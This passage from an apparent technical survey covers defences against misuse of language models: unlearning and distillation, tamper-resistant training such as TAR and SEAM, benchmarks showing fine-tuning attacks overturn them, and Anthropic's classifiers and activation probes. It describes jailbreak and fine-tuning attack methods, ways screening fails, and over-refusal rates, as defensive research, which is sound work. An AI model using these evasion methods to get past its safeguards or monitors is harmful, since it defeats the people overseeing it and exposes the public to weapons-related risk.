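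Lee and colleagues doubted that training a model's outputs could be enough to remove knowledge from it. To test this, they trained a small model on English and Korean, and an oracle on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new model with random weights to copy the oracle's predictions until the outputs of all three were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new model took about as long as the oracle. Models with nearly the same outputs can therefore differ greatly in how quickly they pick up knowledge that one of them was meant to have lost.

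That suggests a practical method, in which the developer suppresses the capability with ordinary unlearning and then trains a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one (distillation). The fresh model, or student, learns only from the predictions of the unlearned model, its teacher, so it doesn't learn the hidden knowledge if the suppression was good. In an arithmetic experiment, a model unlearned with RMU was a poor teacher. It still got 6.8 per cent of the supposedly forgotten problems right, and its student resisted relearning less well than other students did.

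Distilling into a fresh model costs nearly as much as training one. To reduce the cost, UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

*θ*<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>unlearned</sub> + *αβN*

*N* is random noise, *β* scales it, and *α* now sets the amount of damage. With *α* = 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value before the noise is added. More damage made relearning slower, but repair took more computing. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

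Those results come from small models and subjects that are easy to separate, such as Korean and multiplication. The researchers carried out the attacks themselves, running up to 500 training steps at several learning rates and reporting the worst case. They also tested UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, against seven kinds of fine-tuning attack. It slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU fell by about 5 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off.

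Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of Gemma's pretraining corpus. A company has the full corpus for its own models and often distils the large ones into cheaper ones anyway, so it could unlearn first at little extra cost.

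## Training weights to resist later fine-tuning

Most unlearning methods train a model to fail at hazardous questions but don't prepare it for later fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training includes that fine-tuning in the training objective. The developer looks for weights from which harmful fine-tuning either makes little progress or ruins the model before it succeeds.

Training weights to resist fine-tuning cannot make a dangerous capability impossible to recover, because an attacker with enough money could pretrain a new model. The cost of pretraining is therefore an upper limit on the cost of recovery. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) planned for an attacker who would spend only a small fraction of that, for example on 500 steps of fine-tuning.

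### TAR and the simulated attacker

Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), runs one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model. In the outer loop, the developer changes the weights from which the attacker starts. To keep hazardous knowledge out of reach in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they did the following:

1. They gave the model an ordinary safeguard, by training it to turn its activations on hazardous text into random vectors.
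2. They fine-tuned a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would, to predict hazardous text.
3. At intervals during this attack, they measured how much the copy had recovered, using a separate batch of hazardous text.
4. They calculated what change to the copy's weights would reduce the recovery, and applied that change to the original model.
5. In the same update, they trained the original model on ordinary text and penalised shifts in its activations there, to protect its other abilities.
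6. They discarded the copy and repeated the process from step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

The outer loop minimises

*L* = *λ*<sub>TR</sub> × mean of *L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the set of weights the developer will release, and attack(*θ*) is what they become after a simulated attack. *L*<sub>TR</sub> measures the recovery, *L*<sub>retain</sub> measures the damage to other abilities, and the two *λ*s set the balance. In step 4, TAR simplifies the calculation by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it assumes that a change that helps after the attack will also help if made before it. An exact calculation would trace the effect of each change in *θ* through the whole attack, which may not be feasible in a large model.

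Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with an *L*<sub>TR</sub> that maximises entropy than with the obvious choice, maximising the attacker's prediction loss. Maximising entropy trains the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, and this eventually worked along the entire simulated attack. When they maximised the prediction loss instead, it rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again.

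They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives WMDP scores, including the average over all attacks, and MMLU scores on subjects unrelated to the hazard.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | RMU after attack | MMLU, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
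| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks far better than RMU, but the model lost about 11 points of general ability on average. A smaller *λ*<sub>TR</sub> reduced the loss in the biology model to about 5 points but raised its score after attack to 39.9 per cent. Averaging results across attacks also overstates TAR's protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR's resistance varied when the attacker used low-rank adapters or learning rates unlike those in training.

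The results for refusals were much weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR and 72.5 per cent without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score before any attack from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

A safeguard for open weights should also let honest users fine-tune them. Training the biology-protected model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent and its hazardous biology score by only 2 points. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a user whose data happened to include hazardous material could end up with a poor model.

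### SEAM and the self-destructing model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that lets harmful fine-tuning proceed but is designed to make it damage the model's general abilities so badly that the attacker gains nothing.

Suppose **g**<sub>a</sub> is the gradient on harmful answers and **g**<sub>b</sub> the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −*η***g**<sub>a</sub>, which changes the loss on ordinary text by about −*η*(**g**<sub>a</sub> · **g**<sub>b</sub>). If the gradients are (2, 1) and (−2, 0), their product is −4, so a step with *η* = 0.1 raises the ordinary loss by about 0.4. SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions:

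*L* = *L*<sub>unlearn</sub> + *αL*<sub>refuse</sub> + *β* cos(**g**<sub>a</sub>, **g**<sub>b</sub>)

The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions. *L*<sub>unlearn</sub> makes harmful answers less probable, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more in the process. *L*<sub>refuse</sub> trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the model's general abilities collapsed during SEAM's own training.

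Minimising the cosine directly would require a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too big to compute. Wang and colleagues instead shift the weights slightly, recalculate the gradients and use the difference as an estimate.

SEAM only slightly lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four tests of general ability, from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. Its developers then attacked the model with 250 steps of fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. The model stayed harmless at the lowest learning rate. At the highest, its general score fell below 30 per cent, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. The developers counted an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeded 10 per cent while the general score stayed above 30, and reported that none of their main attacks achieved both.

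One of their supplementary tests did meet that definition, though narrowly. They trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the others. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness reached 11.7 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for the undefended model under the same attack. SEAM therefore helped, but its general score was still 49.7, so the attack had not triggered the intended collapse in general ability.

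Diluting the harmful data also kept the model from destroying itself. When a fifth of the attacker's examples were harmful and the rest ordinary, the general score stayed at 50.8 per cent and harmfulness reached 9.5, just under the threshold, compared with 76.6 without SEAM. Wang and colleagues leave to future work stronger attacks that try to preserve the model's abilities.

### What the training costs

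TAR simulates 48,000 attack steps (750 rounds of 64), which Tamirisa and colleagues ran on eight high-end chips. SEAM trains for only 500 steps and simulates no attacks, though the term that opposes the gradients roughly triples its training time. For a developer who has already paid for pretraining, the general ability lost under TAR may well matter more than the computation it requires.

### How the claims held up

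*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and others, 2024) retested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), the retests showed that changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data could overturn the original conclusions. An attacker might make any of these changes without trying to defeat the defence.

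Tamirisa and colleagues found the causes of two of the problems. Their supposedly harmless retain data contained a lot of hazardous material, which had left the model vulnerable to prompts. The vulnerability disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the model. A software fault had also overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks presented examples only in orders already used in training. After they fixed it, TAR still consistently resisted 500 steps of fine-tuning, but at 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the examples, so an attacker can reshuffle the data and try again.

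That is consistent with Casper and colleagues' report that such defences withstand at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests, although defenders claim more. Casper and colleagues add that models whose defences survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. One example is the TAR model that Che and colleagues attacked, which could barely hold a conversation.

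Zloczower and colleagues tested whether six other defences withstand prolonged fine-tuning. They applied each defence to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

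Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but the smallest increase was only 0.022. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable than the undefended Zephyr from the start. In some other runs, the attack recovered harmful behaviour only by damaging the model. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between the defences mean little.

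In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning succeeded against the TAR and SEAM defences 16 to 96 per cent of the time.

### TamperBench

TamperBench, the benchmark from Hossain and colleagues discussed earlier, is the broadest test so far. Its main experiment covers 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking.

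Hossain and colleagues attacked each model in nine ways:

- two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, one changing all the weights and one using low-rank adapters
- the same two kinds of fine-tuning on harmful data, and a multilingual version
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak
- one attack that alters activations while the model runs.

Each pairing of model and attack had 40 trials, for a total of 7,560. The 10 per cent limit on lost general ability is relative to the model's original score, so a model that started at 45 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had to score at least 40.5 per cent afterwards.

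Every model, with or without an added defence, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning that makes the model's objectives conflict was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with low-rank adapters, so an attacker does not need the most sophisticated method.

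TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. But it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack, from 45 per cent to about 18. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's general ability and made it somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 instead of 0.35. It did not change the average score after malicious attacks.

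These scores measure whether a model gives convincing answers to harmful requests, whereas TAR's best results were on hazardous knowledge. TamperBench therefore doesn't directly contradict the WMDP scores that Tamirisa and colleagues reported. But it shows that a model trained to resist fine-tuning can still end up complying with most harmful requests.

In the benchmark, the effect of ordinary post-training on tamper resistance differed between the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended up less harmful than their base versions. Qwen3-4B, for example, had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. Post-trained Llama 3 models ended up more harmful than their base versions, clearly so at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

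The score's components help explain the contrast. After tampering, the post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base models but wrote better answers to harmful requests. The post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often and wrote worse answers. Post-training can therefore raise the score by making a model better at answering questions, even if the model refuses just as often.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models. Four of the defences changed average harmfulness under malicious attack by at most 0.04 on the two post-trained models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, but harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

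Larger models were no safer. In smaller searches using 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, each higher than the 8-billion-parameter model in its family.

### Why resistance to one attacker may not carry over

Each of the 15 defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed makes narrow assumptions about the attack. Some protect against small changes to the weights or activations, and others against a short simulated attack like TAR's. SEAM relies on a link between harmful and ordinary learning that it trains into the model. After release, however, the attacker chooses the data, the settings and the length of the attack, and continued training can move the weights out of the region where the protection works.

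An early version of TAR failed when the attacker trained the model first on ordinary text and then on hazardous biology, which raised its WMDP score to 58.7 per cent. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulations used in training, and the score after the full 500-step attack fell to 29.7 per cent. Developers can evidently fix such weaknesses once they know about them, but they have to find them before releasing open weights.

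Longer simulated attacks also gave longer protection, but TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update, so long attacks take a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each attack over many updates. It simulates a 300-step attack, records the total change in the weights as a vector **δ**, and spends the next 1,000 steps training the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without **δ** added to its weights. Fifteen rounds require only 4,500 simulated attack steps. In the paper's comparison, ordinary safety training took 1 hour, TAR 2.5 hours and PATCHER 2.25 hours, or 1.55 when the attack and defence ran in parallel.

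The researchers then attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it for 2,000 steps on harmful examples from three collections. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

| Source of the attacker's examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (also used in PATCHER's training) | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
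| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's large advantage on familiar data almost disappears on Toxic-DPO. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training throughout, so its settings may not have suited this model. Nobody has yet reported an independent test of PATCHER like the one that exposed TAR's problems.

The paper also derives a limit on how far the defender's training updates can stray from the ideal ones. In simplified form, the relative error *σ* satisfies

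*σ* ≤ *aT*<sub>real</sub> + *b*(*T*<sub>real</sub> − *T*<sub>sim</sub>)

where *T*<sub>real</sub> and *T*<sub>sim</sub> are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, and *a* and *b* depend on the learning rate and the shape of the loss. The defender wants *σ* well below 1, because only then are small updates sure to help. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.0002. Against a 2,000-step attack, simulating 300 steps gives a limit of 0.74, and simulating all 2,000 gives 0.40. Against 10,000 steps, even a full simulation gives 2, and the guarantee is gone.

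This doesn't prove that the defence must fail against a long attack, since the true error may be far below the limit. The derivation also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's data and learning rate, which is optimistic. Casper and colleagues say there may be a fundamental limit on how deeply any method applied after pretraining can remove knowledge, but they don't prove this either. They suggest simulating a wider range of attacks, and running tamper-resistant training for longer or during pretraining.

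Even a defence that survived thousands of fine-tuning steps might not add much to the cost of recovering the capability. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, not counting the work of finding the data. Filtering the pretraining data has proved more durable so far, but a developer who has already trained a model would have to retrain it from scratch to use this method.

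## Screening requests and answers with classifiers

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can run a separate classifier alongside the model and withhold any answer the classifier labels harmful, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's training. Like steering, this works only while the company runs the model, but fine-tuning the model doesn't change the classifier's weights.

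### From a written policy to a blocked answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built Anthropic's first system of this kind as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of the content to restrict and the content to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals was on the first list and explaining high-school chemistry on the second.
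2. A model without refusal training wrote requests covering every item, with harmful and harmless answers to each.
3. They multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks.
4. They fine-tuned two language models on the results, one to score requests and the other to score answers. They added ordinary harmless requests to limit false alarms.
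5. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. One limit was 0.5 per cent of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats.

Anthropic's system blocks an exchange that scores above the threshold. A developer could also have a model rewrite the answer without the dangerous detail, or send the exchange to a better classifier or a person. If the policy changes, the developer edits the constitution and retrains the classifiers, which takes far less work than retraining the main model.

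Users watch an answer appear as the model writes it, so the answer classifier can't wait for the end. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once an estimate passes the threshold. A single high estimate is enough to do this, so Sharma and colleagues gradually switched to training the classifier on its highest estimate so far:

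*p* = (1 − *ω*)*p*<sub>t</sub> + *ω* max(*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the estimate at token *t*, and *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights.

### Attacks on the first version

The main test was a bug-bounty programme with about 183 active participants. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. They consider universal jailbreaks the most serious kind because a novice would need reliable answers to many questions. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader counted a question as answered if the response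 had at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, and nine reports answered more than six. When the grader required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. However, this prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so the result is weak evidence about a system that people would be willing to use.

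Replaying a sample of the participants' prompts gave a rough idea of what each safeguard contributed. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of the prompts. This figure was low because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the safeguards. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14 per cent, adding the request classifier lowered it to 2 per cent, and adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5 per cent.

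Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system for screening chemical weapons content, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, reports that the system cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, a statistically insignificant increase.

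In February 2025, Anthropic put a demonstration of its classifiers online for a week and challenged people to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Anthropic points out that attackers in the demonstration learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

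Partial protection may still help if a weapon takes many steps to make. In a simplified version of Sharma and colleagues' argument, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. They present their model only as an illustration. Its weak point is that it assumes the steps are independent, when a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. An attacker might also find a missing step in a textbook.

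### Reading the request, the answer or both

A classifier that reads only the request can block it before the model writes anything, but it has to infer from the wording what the answer will contain. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested such filters on 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins. They trained a small biomedical language model as a filter, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless protein requests. It blocked 98.9 per cent of the harmful test requests and 1.0 per cent of harmless ones. Two general-purpose filters, tested in front of a Llama model that refused almost nothing itself, did much worse. Llama Guard 3 blocked 84 per cent of the harmful requests and ShieldGemma 25 per cent, and each blocked around a tenth of the harmless ones.

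When Quan and colleagues presented the harmful requests as legitimate research, the share their filter missed rose about sevenfold, from 1.1 to 8.0 per cent.

They also trained a filter on the same examples without the biomedical background. It blocked even fewer harmless protein requests (0.7 per cent), but it cut one Gemini model's score on a biology exam from 94.0 to 55.5 per cent, presumably by blocking exam questions. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the developer says which harmless requests it was measured on.

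Reading the answer gets round the problem of hidden intentions, provided the classifier can interpret what it reads. Proteins are a hard case, because a dangerous sequence and a meaningless one are both just strings of letters. Quan and colleagues asked language models to judge the sequences, and the best recognised only 17.5 per cent of those that specialised software predicted to be both plausible and toxic. (These are software predictions, and nobody made the proteins to check them.)

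Anthropic's two classifiers had a different weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. The attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science exam, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. If the 25 per cent expected from guessing is subtracted from each score, the model kept about half of its normal score under the first attack and about 15 per cent under the second. A better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

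The solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the request, then keeps scoring the whole conversation, including the request, as the answer grows. It needed no new training method, because the existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. Red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt. But a fairly large model now had to process every answer, so screening needed 50 per cent more computing.

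### Ten harmful exchanges in ten million

Cost and false alarms are both reasons to screen in stages. Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

- Harmful exchanges flagged: 9.
- False alarms: 0.1 per cent of 9,999,990, or about 10,000.
- Share of flags that are correct: 9/10,009, or about 1 in 1,100.

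A second classifier could check everything the first one flags. If it clears 99 per cent of the false alarms and confirms 90 per cent of the harmful exchanges, about 100 false alarms and 8 harmful exchanges remain flagged, so about 1 flag in 13 is correct. However, the two stages together catch only 81 per cent of the harmful exchanges, because each misses 10 per cent of the harmful exchanges it receives.

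The company can recover most of that loss by lowering the first threshold, since the first stage no longer refuses anyone. If the first stage passes on 5 per cent of the traffic, including 99 per cent of the harmful exchanges, the same second stage catches 89 per cent of all harmful exchanges. The second stage must then check 500,000 harmless exchanges instead of 10,000, and it wrongly refuses 5,000 of them.

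These calculations assume that the second classifier easily clears the harmless exchanges that the first one wrongly flags. In practice, those exchanges are the ones that look most like harmful ones, and two similar classifiers may well make the same mistakes.

Wrongly refusing 5,000 of 10 million exchanges is a tolerable nuisance, but one flag is very weak evidence for a decision about a user, such as banning an account. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at people who set off the classifiers repeatedly. Harmless users can also do this, because false alarms cluster among people such as vaccine researchers, who often ask about viruses. If false alarms were spread randomly across exchanges at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a harmless user with 100 exchanges would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more.

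Even a person may find an exchange hard to judge. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems stopped a request for help with a grant application for research to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic counts this as misuse, but some scientists do this kind of work legally, so the right decision depends partly on who is asking.

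### Probes on the model's own activations

Cunningham and colleagues first tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. The smaller one screened all traffic and passed about 10 per cent of it to the larger one, so the cascade should need about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much computing as running the larger one on everything. Altogether, screening needed 5.4 times less computing than with the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from updating the larger classifier and optimising it better.

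In this cascade the small classifier accounted for 77 per cent of the cost, so they looked for a cheaper first stage. While writing an answer, the main model has already computed activations that contain information about whether the exchange is harmful. A linear probe turns them into a probability:

*p*<sub>t</sub> = *σ*(**w** · **h**<sub>t</sub> + *b*)

The vector **h**<sub>t</sub> contains the activations from every layer at token *t*, **w** and *b* are learned, and *σ* is the logistic function. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token for a mid-sized open model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

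Training a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to suspect harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's training loss by how harmful the probe currently scored it:

weight of token *t* = exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>) / sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens

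Here *z* is the probe's score before *σ* turns it into a probability. If three tokens score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.6, 4.7 and 94.7 per cent, so training depends mostly on the third. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm. The scores were also averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not set off the probe.

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe beat the small classifier and nearly matched the large one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers, whose mistakes overlapped more.

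Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. The recorded attacks are weak evidence for this because the people who wrote them were not trying to fool a probe. Red-teaming of the finished system is better evidence.

Fine-tuning could be more of a problem for probes than for separate classifiers, because it changes the activations that a probe reads. Cao and colleagues' probes still worked at the end of the request after harmless fine-tuning, but someone might deliberately train a model to hide the signal. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models should therefore retest the probe on each new version.

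### The system Anthropic put into production

The final design runs a probe on all traffic. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores (55 per cent probe, 45 per cent classifier). The table shows, for all four designs, the computing used relative to the first design, the high-risk jailbreaks that red-teamers found, and the share of real traffic refused. A high-risk jailbreak gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

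| Design | Computing | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. According to Anthropic, the final system needs roughly 1 per cent of the computing used to run the main model. That fits the earlier figure, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 per cent is 0.8 per cent.

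The refusal rate improved by less than the 87 per cent drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 per cent comes from the 2025 paper, which used different classifiers and a small sample. The final design's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the first design in the table, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05 per cent comes from a month of screening real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges.

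The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. At the first design's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, and gave later participants sample questions with marking schemes. These samples probably made the attacks better, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

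Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Participants in the bounty programme had not found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters are evidently not the strongest attackers. The blogger thezvi (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Anthropic Risk Report* from a later Anthropic document, in which the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

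### How other companies' filters change after release

OpenAI also screens in two stages, according to an OpenAI description that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A fast classifier determines only whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute checks the conversations that are. The first classifier doesn't have to assess intent, but it sends a biologist's harmless questions to the second stage along with the dangerous ones.

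Outsiders can detect some companies' filters from the way requests fail. A refusal in the model's own words comes from its training, while an error from the API usually comes from a classifier outside it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses this distinction. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts that experts sorted into three tiers of risk:

- Catastrophe Avoidance covers the narrow set of most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict.
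- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about.
- Related Biology covers harmless questions, some of them close to the boundary, that a model should answer for anyone.

The "refuse" score is the share of prompts in the first two tiers that the model refuses, and the "permit" score is the share of the third that it answers. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, because the results for one model can change long after release:

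| Model | Period | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November 2026 | steady at about 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | early October to early November 2026 | 88.5% → about 80% | slight rise, to about 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | between two earlier runs | 46% → 74% | steady |

SecureBio attributes the Claude and Grok changes to changes in the number of API blocks. Gemini's refusals changed from polite deflections to almost entirely API blocks, so Google probably added or tightened a filter. Grok refused fewer questions, both harmless and dangerous, which is what a higher threshold would produce. Opus 5.5 answered many more of the harmless questions but no more of the dangerous ones, which suggests that Anthropic improved the classifier's accuracy near the boundary. A higher threshold could have had the same effect if the dangerous prompts all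 scored far above it.

A safety evaluation published at launch can therefore be out of date within weeks, whether the system has become stricter or more permissive. An average over all traffic can also hide problems in one subject. On BioTIER in late October, Opus 5.5 failed to answer nearly two-thirds of the harmless biology prompts, but a company whose users rarely ask about biology could still report a tiny overall refusal rate. BioTIER measures how a system handles plain questions, so a high refuse score doesn't show that the system would withstand a jailbreak.

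### Eleven months without the classifiers

A classifier can only block traffic that passes through it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, from May 2025 until April 2026, its biological classifiers had not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that would have stopped even a low-skilled attacker.

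The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers had no record that would show the blocks were missing. Anthropic was paying people to attack its classifiers during the same period, but those tests measured how well the classifiers worked on traffic that reached them and could not reveal a route that bypassed them.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. If the search covered only the contractors' side of each conversation, though,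 it could have missed people who disguised their aims, as any request-only classifier could.

The gap also undermined Anthropic's February safety assessment, which rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms, where the classifiers were still off. Anthropic has since changed the rating to low and says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. A separate failure on the same platforms gave a few contractors access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks.

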